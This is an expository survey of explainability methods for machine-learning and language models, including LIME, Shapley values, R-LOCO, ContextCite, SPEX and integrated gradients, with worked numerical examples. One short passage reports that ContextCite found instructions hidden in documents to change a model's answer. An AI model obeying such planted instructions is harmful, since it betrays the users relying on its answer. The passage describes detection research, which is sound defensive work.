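The reply to the whole objection is that the model f does return 0.9 for a pregnant man. Hase and colleagues accept this much. An earlier argument was that nobody can tell whether a score drops because information was lost or because the input is strange. They answer that the cause is clear for a single trained model, because someone replaced the features and the output changed. If someone had trained the model on such inputs to make them familiar, it would be a different model.

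The reply is convincing for someone who wants to know how the model handles every possible input. Clinics make data-entry errors, and a clerk who ticks the wrong box can record a pregnant woman as male. If the model then nearly doubles her risk score, it has a fault worth finding, and only an unrealistic input will reveal it.

This argument is much less convincing as a defence of the coefficient of "woman" in an explanation of a correctly recorded patient. Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and that random seeds and settings shouldn't influence the explanation. A model can also behave differently on altered inputs than on real ones, so an explanation based on altered inputs can mislead an auditor.

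Developers who can retrain a model can check how much this matters for a particular explanation. They can train it several times with different random seeds, keep the versions that agree on real records, and explain the same prediction from each. If "woman" gets +0.06 in one version and −0.06 in another, the sign depends more on the seed than on the patients' records.

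## Whether the weights measure a feature's effect

People use "effect" to mean at least three different things. A surrogate's coefficient, such as −0.70 for the word "not", can directly estimate only one of them, however many samples the surrogate uses.

### Three kinds of effect

In an invented example, a model predicts a restaurant review's star rating. It returns 1.8 for "Cold soup. We left hungry."

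| Effect of the cold soup | What changes | Where the change shows | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input effect | Someone deletes "Cold" and leaves the other words alone | The model's score | 1.8 − 2.1 = −0.3 |
| Property effect | The soup is hot, so the diner writes "Hot soup. We left happy." | The model's score | 1.8 − 4.6 = −2.8 |
| Outcome effect | The soup is hot | Whether the diner comes back | Unknown without evidence about diners |

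The property effect is much larger because hot soup would have changed the second sentence too. The outcome effect doesn't involve the model.

A surrogate is well suited to estimating the input effect because LIME removes features from the input and records the resulting score. For the chosen removal rule, the coefficient equals this effect if the features don't interact or the fit uses the leave-one-out kernel. Otherwise the coefficient depends on the kernel, as in the "not good" example, where the sign of the coefficient for "good" changed with the kernel.

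A surrogate's coefficient equals the property effect only if the property shows up in one feature and nothing else in the input depends on it. For example, a model's score might be 0.1 + 0.1 × smoker + 0.5 × cough, in a population where smoking raises the share of people with a cough from 20% to 60%. A perfect surrogate gives smoking a coefficient of 0.1, but the average property effect is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, because smoking also makes a cough more likely. Conditional averaging doesn't solve this, because it uses correlations regardless of causal direction and would also adjust features that cause people to smoke.

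For the weights to measure a feature's effect on the outcome, the model itself would also have to capture what causes the outcome, which models trained to predict often don't. The model with the faulty thermometer was right to subtract the room's warmth from the reading, even though warming the room would not cure a fever.

### Credit for columns that are not in use

Critics argue that the weights are a poor guide even to the input effect. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, make this case under conditions that should suit the methods, with independent features and exact calculations. Their example has six columns, each spread evenly between −1 and 1:

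f(x) = x₁ + x₂ if x₆ ≤ 0, and x₃ + x₄ if x₆ > 0

The model uses column 6 to choose which pair of columns to add, and column 5 has no effect. The table shows explanations for an invented input where the model adds columns 1 and 2, giving a score of 0.3. The leave-one-out effects and Shapley values use marginal averaging, and the LIME coefficients are those of the default tabular version with unlimited samples.

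| Column | Value | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value | Default LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.48 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 (switch) | −0.3 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.01 |

Changing column 3 has no effect on this score unless the switch changes as well. Yet column 3 gets the largest Shapley value, and LIME gives columns 3 and 4 almost three times as much weight as the two columns that determine the score.

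In half of the orders that the Shapley value averages over, column 3 comes before the switch. The model's average output still includes cases where the switch selects columns 3 and 4, so setting column 3 to 0.8 raises that average by 0.4. In the other half, the switch is already set and column 3 adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.2. Default LIME has a similar problem because the switch is on the other side in 48% of its weighted samples.

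Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version for Shapley values, covering any model that divides the inputs into boxes and uses a separate linear formula in each. In such a model, a feature's Shapley value is a sum of terms from all the boxes, including those that don't contain the explained input. They extend the conclusion to neural networks, many of which are also linear in pieces. But the pieces of a network are usually not boxes, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. For LIME, they give experiments but no theorem.

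They also overstate the result. In their abstract, they object to crediting features that don't influence the model's output, such as those with a zero coefficient in a linear model. But their own formula gives zero to a feature the model never uses, like column 5. The misplaced credit goes to features that matter for other inputs.

Whether giving column 3 credit is a mistake depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone asking why this score differs from the average might accept some credit for column 3, since the average includes cases that depend on it, but the credit would badly mislead someone looking for a column to change. It is harder to justify in LIME, which is meant to be local, and Ribeiro and colleagues say that features that are important globally may not be important locally. The fault here is in LIME's default sampling. If the samples were the input plus normally distributed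 noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, without bins, the linear fit would give columns 1 and 2 coefficients close to 1 and the others coefficients close to zero.

In simulations with three artificial models, Amoukou and Brunel measured the share of the columns in use, excluding the switches, that each method ranked at the top. On the six-column model, the share was 53% for LIME and 41% for Shapley values. On the other two models, it was 43% and 44% for LIME, and 30% and 44% for Shapley values.

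The 41% is hard to reconcile with their formula. In the six-column model, a column in use is credited with three quarters of its value and an unused column with one quarter, so one should be able to identify about 80% of the columns in use from exact Shapley values. The experiment may have differed from its description. The worked example is better evidence than the simulation, but it supports only the milder conclusion that unused columns sometimes outrank used ones.

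Amoukou and Brunel also tested LIME on a dataset of German credit applications. When they halved the kernel width, 20% of the coefficients changed sign.

### One explanation for each region

Their alternative, R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates), explains groups of similar cases instead of single inputs. It has four steps:

1. Train one model on all the columns, and one more for each column with that column left out.
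2. For each row of data, record how much worse the prediction gets without each column.
3. Group the rows for which these lists of losses are similar.
4. To explain an input, find the group whose members are closest to it and report that group's average losses.

For the six-column model, a perfect grouping separates the rows by the switch. On the explained input's side of the switch, the average loss in squared error is 1/3 for each of columns 1, 2 and 6 and zero for the rest, so the unused columns get no credit. In the simulations, R-LOCO found 97%, 86% and 67% of the columns in use.

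The guarantee holds only when a group lies entirely on one side of the switch. Amoukou and Brunel give a model for which their basic version can't form such groups. The model returns x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when x₁ is negative. Leaving out either column increases the squared error by x₂² in both cases, so the lists of losses look the same on both sides. Recording the direction of the error as well as its size solves the problem in this example.

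R-LOCO also lacks some of what people want from a local explanation. Every input in a group gets the same numbers, so a row with 0.01 in column 1 gets as much credit for that column as a row with 0.9. The basic losses don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the score. As with ROAR, retraining hides the importance of duplicate features, so two identical columns would both get zero. R-LOCO seems better for finding which features matter in each part of the data than for explaining one person's score.

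### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) prove that attributions from methods that are both complete and linear can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and a reference score, such as the average. It is linear if its explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of its explanations of each. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

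For example, two invented models predict the risk of a side effect from a single feature, the dose of a drug. Doses in the data are spread evenly from 0 to 10 mg. Both models return 0.2 for doses below 4 mg or above 6 mg. Between 4 and 6 mg, model A's score rises from 0.4 to 0.6, while model B's falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The patient takes 5 mg.

| Model | Score at 5 mg | Average score | Shapley value of dose | LIME with five bins | Slope per mg between 4 and 6 |
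|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.26 | +0.24 | +0.30 | +0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.26 | +0.24 | +0.30 | −0.1 |

With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at 0.5 − 0.26 = 0.24. A doctor who sees +0.24 can't tell whether a slightly higher dose would raise or lower the predicted risk. Any rule that infers the direction from this number gives the same answer for both models, so it is wrong about one of them. If the two models are equally likely, the rule is no more accurate than a random guess.

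The theorems require a class of models flexible enough to contain such pairs, and neural networks easily meet this requirement. The theorems show that the methods can fail in this way, but not that they fail on every model. A doctor who already knew that the predicted risk never falls as the dose rises could rule out model B.

The theorems don't cover LIME, because its coefficients don't have to add up to a fixed total. But a method the theorems don't cover can still fail to distinguish the two models. A linear fit to doses between 4 and 6 would distinguish them, but the table shows that default tabular LIME with five equal bins would not, because the slope inside the bin cancels out. Bilodeau and colleagues tested LIME in experiments, and it did better than chance on some tasks with tabular data but was close to chance on images.

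They recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model repeatedly. For the doctor's question, two runs, at 5 mg and 5.5 mg, would be enough. This works well when someone has a specific change in mind, but less well when they don't know which of 200 words to ask about.

### Restaurant reviews that people rewrote

Measuring a property's effect requires a second input that shows what the first would have been if the property had been different. The benchmark *CEBaB* (2022) uses human editors to write these second inputs. The editors started from 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and changed one aspect at a time, either food, service, ambiance or noise. For example, they changed bad food to good food, or good service to no mention of service. With the edits, the collection has 15,089 texts, and each has star ratings from five people.

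The effect of the food on a model's output for one review is the difference between the model's scores for the edited and original versions. These differences can be averaged over many reviews. Researchers can compare the measured effects with an explanation method's estimates, which are made without seeing the edited versions.

In one original review, the food was average and the service terrible. When an editor changed the food to "above average", the most common rating rose from 2 stars to 3. LIME can't make this edit, because "above" isn't in the original. Removing "average" is closer to the edits in the collection that remove all information about the food. A LIME coefficient for a phrase about food is therefore more comparable with those edits than with a change from bad food to good.

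The edits aren't perfect either. To make one restaurant noisy, an editor replaced the statement that it was a hotel restaurant with a statement that it was extremely loud. A change in the score might therefore come from adding the noise or from removing the hotel. An edited review may also differ from what the diner would have written after a better meal. Still, having people rewrite whole phrases comes much closer to measuring a property effect than deleting words at random does.

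Later work uses the collection to build explanations as well as to test them. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) trains a second network to imitate how the first one's output changes when an aspect changes. The human edits provide 19,684 training pairs. Without such edits, the method can use another real review with the desired combination of aspects, though that review will differ in many other ways. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) looks for the part of a language model's internal state that encodes an aspect, and tests the effect of changing that part directly on the same reviews. Both approaches need more than the inputs and outputs that LIME uses, because someone must first name the aspects and label reviews for them.

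### Finding the words a small model used

The original evidence for LIME is more favourable. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two readable models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, to classify product reviews. They limited each model to at most ten words per review, so they knew which words it had used. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered more than 90% of these words on average for both models, on both book and DVD reviews.

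"Why Should I Trust You?" compared LIME with a greedy method that repeatedly removes the word that contributes most to the prediction. The greedy method did much worse than LIME on decision trees, where changing a single word often has no effect.

These results are compatible with the six-column example because the two tests count different mistakes. Recall is the share of the words used by the model that appear in the explanation. If a model used four words, a ten-word explanation that included all four would score 100% despite its six irrelevant words. Amoukou and Brunel's measure includes only as many columns as the model used, so each wrong column takes the place of a right one. Recall also ignores the size and sign of the coefficients. The experiment is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant words in a small text model, but it doesn't test whether a word with a coefficient of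 0.3 changes the model's prediction by 0.3.

### Huskies, wolves and 27 students

An explanation with inaccurate details could still help people notice a fault in a model. To test this, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. It labeled new photographs "wolf" whenever they had snow or a light background at the bottom.

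Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw the classifier's predictions for ten pictures. Two of the predictions were wrong. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's explanations of those predictions.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
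| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. The fault was also easy for LIME to show, because snow occupies patches of the picture and is plainly not part of a wolf.

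Another experiment asked crowd workers without machine-learning training to improve the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". In each of three rounds, workers saw ten explained posts and marked words to delete, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. A full sequence of three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work. Accuracy on the separate web pages rose, although the workers didn't know those pages existed. This improvement is stronger evidence than the students' opinions because it measures the classifier's performance. It doesn't show that LIME's coefficients were needed, since a list of the words most common in each class might have exposed the same problem.

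Later tests gave more mixed results. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to predict a model's output with and without explanations. They compared five kinds of explanation on text and tables and found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped with tables but not clearly with text. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them, so a user's feeling that they understand the model isn't good evidence that they do.

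In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) studied a case the husky experiment leaves out, where users don't know what fault to look for. They trained image models to rely on artificial cues and found that several types of explanation, including feature attributions, were ineffective at revealing cues the user didn't already suspect. Cues that people can't easily see, such as a blurred background, were especially hard to detect. Attributions also sometimes pointed to a cue the model didn't use.

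### Methods and metrics that disagree

Krishna and colleagues found that attribution methods often give different results, which suggests that they don't all measure the same effect. *GRANITE* (2026) lists several later studies that found contradictory explanations of the same model.

Disagreement alone doesn't show that any method is wrong. In the six-column example, the leave-one-out effect, the Shapley value and the LIME coefficient of column 3 are 0, 0.20 and 0.48. All three are correct by their own definitions, which measure different things. The disagreement is a useful sign that features interact. Restricting the data to rows where the switch selects columns 1 and 2 makes the model a simple sum, and the leave-one-out effects and Shapley values are then identical. *GRANITE* builds on this idea by looking for regions of the data where different explanations agree.

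Automatic metrics don't show which method is best either. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its mean, on 32 datasets and three types of model. The table gives the average results for models with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) between 70% and 75%, on cases all three models classified correctly.

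| Metric | LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.488 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.17 | 1.11 | 0.13 |

The faithfulness estimate alters features and checks whether the score changes most for those with large attributions. Feature ablation calculates its attributions in almost the same way, so its high result is almost guaranteed, as Pereira and colleagues point out. The three methods are nearly equal on selectivity, which is a deletion test. Average sensitivity measures how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and LIME does far better on it than KernelSHAP.

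LIME's low faithfulness may be due more to its settings than to the method. Pereira and colleagues ran it with only 200 samples and a kernel width of 0.1, on datasets with an average of 93 columns. With the kernel formula from the LIME package, a sample that differs from the input by one standard deviation in a single column would have a weight of e⁻⁵⁰, which is practically zero. They suggest that the kernel width is a likely cause, but they didn't try another value.

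They also conclude that a dataset's complexity affects the quality of explanations more than the model's accuracy does. Their strongest correlation, 0.71, is between the number of features and a metric of how widely credit is spread across features in an explanation. But the metric's maximum is the logarithm of the number of features, so some correlation is unavoidable.

### The question a weight does answer

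Defenders of local surrogates can accept most of these results. Ribeiro and colleagues never claimed that a coefficient measures a property effect or an outcome effect. On this defence, a coefficient correctly measures only how much higher the simple model's score is when the feature is kept than when it is removed. The simple model is the one that best fits the black-box model's scores on these altered copies, given the weights assigned to the copies.

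Apart from sampling error and the effect of any penalty, the coefficient is correct by construction. In the critics' examples, the 0.48 for column 3 correctly describes a fit to samples from the whole table, and the +0.30 for the dose correctly compares one range of doses with the rest.

The defence is sound, but it makes the explanation less useful than it looks. Most people want to know what would happen if they changed something, not which line best fits a set of altered inputs. The coefficient helps them only when it is close to the effect of that change. This is most likely when the features hardly interact, the altered copies stay close to the input, and the removal matches the change the reader has in mind.

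The defence also holds only if readers know what the weights measure. A chart that labels a bar "dose: +0.30" doesn't show the bins, the kernel or the replacement values, so a doctor will naturally read it as the effect of giving more of the drug. A label such as "average score for 4 to 6 mg, compared with other doses" would be accurate and much harder to misread.

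## Explaining a language model's answer by removing parts of its prompt

A surrogate needs a number to fit, but a language model that answers a question from supplied documents returns text. The number is usually the probability of the original answer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Testing a sentence in the prompt means removing it and recalculating the probability of the same answer, without generating a new one.

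*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to find the parts of a prompt that caused an answer, which can differ from the parts that support it. For example, a sentence that the model misinterprets can cause a wrong answer without supporting it.

### ContextCite step by step

ContextCite adapts LIME to generated text. It takes a question, a context such as an encyclopedia article, and the model's answer, then proceeds as follows:

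1. Split the context into sources, which are normally sentences.
2. Draw random masks that keep each source with probability 1/2.
3. For each mask, delete the removed sources and calculate the probability p of the original answer.
4. Convert p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).
5. Fit a lasso to the log-odds and report its coefficients as the sources' scores.

The log-odds scale suits a linear model because it has no upper or lower limit, so the surrogate can't predict an impossible probability. A score of 2.94 means that keeping the source multiplies the odds of the answer by about 19.

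In one example, 32 masks were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The lasso can find a good solution from so few masks if only a few sentences matter, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this was often the case. In theory, the number of masks needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

All masks have equal weight, and a typical one removes half the context. The surrogate is therefore local only in that it concerns one prompt and one answer. Without the lasso penalty, its scores would approach the Banzhaf values of the log-odds. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried the Shapley kernel, but removing the sources it ranked highest affected the answer less than removing those ranked highest under equal weights.

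Explaining an answer takes about 32 times as much computation as generating it, although the runs can take place in parallel. The same runs can explain every sentence of the answer, using each sentence's probability given the text before it. This works less well when one sentence follows from another. If an answer says that a man was born in 1990 and is therefore 34, removing his birth year from the context may have little effect on the probability of "34", because his age follows from the first statement.

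### Two tests and later results

A deletion test removes the k highest-scoring sources and measures how far the answer's log-probability falls. A second test draws new random masks, adds up the scores of the sources each mask keeps, and calculates the rank correlation between these sums and the answer's actual probabilities under the same masks.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two small models from 2024. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out effects, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) repeated the tests and added two newer models. The table shows ContextCite's rank correlations on two question-answering datasets and one dataset of news summaries.

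| Model | TyDi QA | Hotpot QA | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

These were the highest correlations among the four methods, but when the test removed only the top source, AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out effects, did better in all six comparisons on the Qwen models. Trinh and colleagues note that each test favours the method it resembles. The correlation test repeats ContextCite's random removals, and the top-source test measures a leave-one-out effect. The correlations are therefore good evidence that ContextCite is faithful on random masks, but not that it is the best method for every purpose.

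There is less evidence on the newest commercial models. One reason, according to *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), is that services that offer a model only through an API typically don't provide the probabilities these methods need.

ContextCite has also helped find planted instructions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents to make the model change its answer, and ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time, though two of the test sets had only about 20 prompts each. In one apparent miss, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire rather than to the planted text. The model also refused when the planted text was absent.

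### Two passages that state the same fact

In an invented example, someone asks when a museum closes on Sundays, and the model answers "5 pm". In the first version of the prompt, passages A and B both state the closing time. In the second, A says the museum closes when the library does, and B says the library closes at 5 pm, so the model needs both.

| Passages kept | Probability of "5 pm", same fact twice | Probability of "5 pm", two halves of a fact |
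|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| only A | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| only B | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A probability of 0.95 corresponds to log-odds of +2.94, and 0.05 to −2.94. The next table compares three ways of describing the passages' effects in log-odds. The interaction is the effect of A when B is present minus its effect when B is absent.

| Measure | Same fact twice | Two halves of a fact |
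|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect of each passage | 0 | 5.89 |
| Coefficient of each passage in a linear fit | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Interaction between the passages | −5.89 | +5.89 |

When the passages repeat each other, neither has a leave-one-out effect, as in the "1 OR 1" example. The linear fit gives both passages credit, but it gives them the same credit when the answer needs both. The scores therefore don't show whether deleting one passage would change nothing or lose the answer. The correlation test can't distinguish the two cases either, because the rank correlation over the four masks is 0.82 in both.

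More copies make the problem worse. With five copies of the fact, each coefficient falls to 0.37. A random mask has a 1 in 32 chance of removing all five, so there is a 36% chance that none of 32 random masks does. In that case, if no other source matters, all the scores will be zero.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often long documents repeat a fact, for example when a sentence restates a number from a chart. For about a fifth of the questions in one benchmark, a required fact also appeared outside the location listed as evidence. They gave four models six-page extracts that contained such copies and hid either the listed location or every copy they had found.

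| Model | Questions first answered correctly | Still correct with the listed location hidden | Still correct with all known copies hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

The samples are small, but the differences are large for every model. The 53% for GPT-6.1 Sol is probably too high, because the model also answered many control questions correctly after the researchers had hidden the only known copy of the fact. In most of those cases, the fact was still visible somewhere they had missed.

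Yuan and colleagues then ran ContextCite on the same extracts with Qwen3-4B and 128 masks. The passage at the listed location had an average rank of 2.7 when there were no copies and 13.0 when there were. With copies present, it received about a third of the usual score, and all the copies together received about as much as a single passage normally would. Adding up the copies' scores can therefore recover the fact's importance, but someone has to identify the copies first. Even hiding every combination of copies can't show which one the model used.

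### Searching for interactions

A surrogate can distinguish the two museum prompts if it has a term for the pair of passages. But a prompt with 1,000 features has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, so fitting a term for each is impractical.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) writes the model's score as a sum of terms, one for each set of features, and searches for the important terms without listing them all. This sum is known as a Fourier transform. The term for a set T equals its coefficient F(T) when the mask keeps an even number of the features in T, and −F(T) when it keeps an odd number. For the pair of museum passages, F is −1.47 if the passages repeat each other and +1.47 if they complete each other.

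SPEX assumes that only a few sets have a large F and that these sets are small. It chooses masks that sort the terms into groups, most of which should contain at most one large term. It then changes the masks in known patterns. Each pattern flips the sign of a term if it contains an odd number of that term's features, so the sequence of signs identifies the term's set of features. Because the patterns come from an error-correcting code, SPEX can still identify the set when some signs are wrong.

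Kang and colleagues report that SPEX reproduces model outputs on randomly masked inputs up to 20% better than methods that don't model interactions. In one question with 128 sentences of context, its strongest three-way interaction was between the three sentences people had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that such human labels are flat lists. The agreement therefore suggests that SPEX found the right sentences, but it can't confirm how they interact.

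*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 features. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so 1,000 features need about 1.5 times as many.

ProxySPEX reduces the computation needed by relying on another regularity. When a large set of features has a strong interaction, its smaller subsets usually have strong terms too. Both museum prompts fit this pattern, because each single passage and the pair have an F of the same size. ProxySPEX fits boosted decision trees to the scores for random masks, with each small tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It then converts the trees into Fourier terms and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough in two of the tests.

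Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX matches the fidelity of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs, and that its fidelity is 15% to 25% higher than the lasso's. ProxySPEX kept improving with more runs after the lasso had stopped. It loses its advantage if the interactions don't follow the pattern it assumes, and Butler and colleagues' simulations confirmed that the trees do poorly in that case.

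Even the smallest setting in these experiments would need about 1,300 runs for 100 sentences, around 40 times as many as ContextCite with 32 masks. A list of 200 interactions is also hard to read. Someone who suspects that two passages repeat each other can check directly by removing both at once, which takes only one extra run.

### From paragraphs to words

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) introduces MExGen, which reduces the number of features instead. Kang and colleagues describe the method as starting with large units, such as paragraphs, and then moving to sentences or words.

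A document with 20 paragraphs, each with five sentences of 20 words, has 2,000 words, so removing each word in turn takes 2,000 runs. Testing the 20 paragraphs, then the ten sentences in the two highest-scoring paragraphs, then the 40 words in the two highest-scoring sentences takes 70 runs. But if the first stage removes one paragraph at a time and two paragraphs contain the same fact, both may score zero, and the search will then never reach the relevant words. MExGen doesn't explicitly test for interactions, though testing every pair of paragraphs is feasible because 20 paragraphs form only 190 pairs.

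MExGen can also replace the answer's probability with a measure of how similar a new answer is to the original. This lets it work with services that return only text, but the result then depends on the choice of similarity measure.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reports a method, AT2, for people with access to a model's internals. AT2 learns to use attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones, to predict the effects of removing parts of the prompt. Once trained, it performs about as well as a surrogate fitted to many masks and takes less computation than one model run.

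### Facts the model learned in training

A source can also score zero because the model learned the same fact in training. If the museum is famous, the model may give "5 pm" a probability of 0.95 even without either passage, and every score will be zero.

Trinh and colleagues tested this by training models further on a set of documents and then including passages from those documents in the prompt. ContextCite's scores tended to fall, and its rankings before and after the training overlapped by only 0.39 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. *Cited but Unused* (2026) found that ContextCite was no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from the supplied passage or from training (AUC 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B).

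Trinh and colleagues count the low scores as a failure, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider them unintuitive but expected. A score of zero is correct if it is meant to show whether the answer would change without the passage. It is misleading if used to decide which documents support the answer, because an irrelevant passage and one that confirms what the model had already learned can both score zero.

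### Four ways to remove a passage

All these scores also depend on what removal means. The main options for a prompt are:

| Method | What the model receives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | A shorter prompt | The remaining sentences can change meaning |
| Insert a placeholder | The prompt with a marked gap | The placeholder can affect the answer |
| Hide the text from attention | The full prompt, with access to one part blocked | It requires control over the model's internals |
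| Generate a substitute | A complete prompt with new text | The new text carries information of its own |

ContextCite deletes sentences, which can change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example in which one sentence is about John, the next is about Charlie, and a third begins with "He". Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John, so the measured effect of the deletion includes this change in meaning.

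SPEX and ProxySPEX replace removed parts of the prompt with a mask token, so the text on either side isn't joined together. But models such as Llama, unlike BERT, aren't trained to fill in masked text, so the mask token may be unlike the inputs they were trained on.

Hiding a passage from attention keeps every other word in place. The passage must be hidden from all later text, including the rest of the prompt, because otherwise the model's internal representation of a later sentence can still carry information from the passage. Substituting other text, as LIME-LLM does for classifiers, also avoids leaving a gap.

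### Resampling a reasoning step

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The answer then follows from the reasoning, just as "34" followed from "1990", so removing parts of the prompt while keeping the reasoning fixed may have little effect on the answer. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) therefore attributes the answer to individual reasoning steps.

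Deleting a step has the same duplicate problem. Suppose a model writes that three tickets at 12 euros each cost 36 euros, then that a 4-euro map brings the total to 40. If the first step is deleted, the second still gives the total, so the model is still very likely to answer "40" and the first step appears not to matter.

Bogdan and colleagues, in *Thought Anchors* (2025), resample a step instead of deleting it. They rerun the model from just before the step, so it writes a new step and the later steps can change too. If 90 of 100 continuations that keep the original step end in "40", compared with 50 of 100 that replace it with a different one, the original step raises the chance of that answer by 0.4.

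Resampling a step requires many complete continuations, whereas deletion requires only the probability of a fixed text. Resampling also measures a different effect, because it compares the step with what the model would probably have written in its place. In this respect it resembles conditional averaging. If most of the new steps only rephrase the original, a necessary calculation will seem unimportant, so the comparison should include only replacements that differ in meaning.

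## Attribution methods that do not fit a local surrogate

Fitting a simple model to the scores of altered inputs is only one way to explain a prediction. The gradient of a neural network shows how the score responds to each feature, and computing it doesn't require removing any features. Other methods search for a rule, or for a change to the input that reverses the prediction. Some models are simple enough to need no separate explanation.

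### The gradient of a two-word review

A gradient lists how fast the score changes as each input changes. A word is normally either in a review or not, so a gradient for "not good" requires scores for reviews in which a word is only partly there. Let g and n be the presence of "good" and "not", each between 0 and 1. The formula

f = 0.5 + 0.4g − 0.1n − 0.7gn

gives the same four scores as the original table and fills in the values between them. Neural networks allow something similar, because they turn each word into a list of numbers that someone can scale down.

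The gradient is 0.4 − 0.7n for "good" and −0.1 − 0.7g for "not", which gives −0.3 and −0.8 when both words are present. These values equal the leave-one-out effects only because the formula is linear in each variable.

Most networks are nonlinear, so the gradient can miss an effect completely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a network whose score rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input is given an attribution of zero even though the score depends entirely on it. The same problem occurred with the applicant who earned 38,000.

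For images, gradients also produce speckled maps that are hard to read. *SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced averaging over noisy copies to reduce the speckle. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), the noise usually has a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. In the two-word review, the averaging changes nothing, because the noise in n averages out of 0.4 − 0.7n. SmoothGrad also matches a linear fit to the same noisy copies, which makes it similar to a local surrogate.

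SmoothGrad doesn't remove features, but the noisy copies it makes of an image can still contain impossible pixel values. Half the copies of a pure white pixel, for instance, are brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to such values and reports that their share reached about 12.6% in one experiment.

### Integrated gradients and the need for a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, gets past the flat regions by following a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

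IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (average rate of change for feature i along the line)

In the flat network, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the rate is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average rate is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in input, 2, gives the input a credit of 1, which is the full change in score.

For "not good", the obvious baseline is the empty review. Halfway along the line from the baseline to "not good", both words are half present, and the model's output changes with "good" at a rate of 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05. This rate changes steadily along the line, so its halfway value is also its average, and "good" gets a credit of +0.05. "Not" gets −0.45 by the same calculation. The credits add up to −0.40, the change in output from 0.5 for the empty review to 0.1 for "not good".

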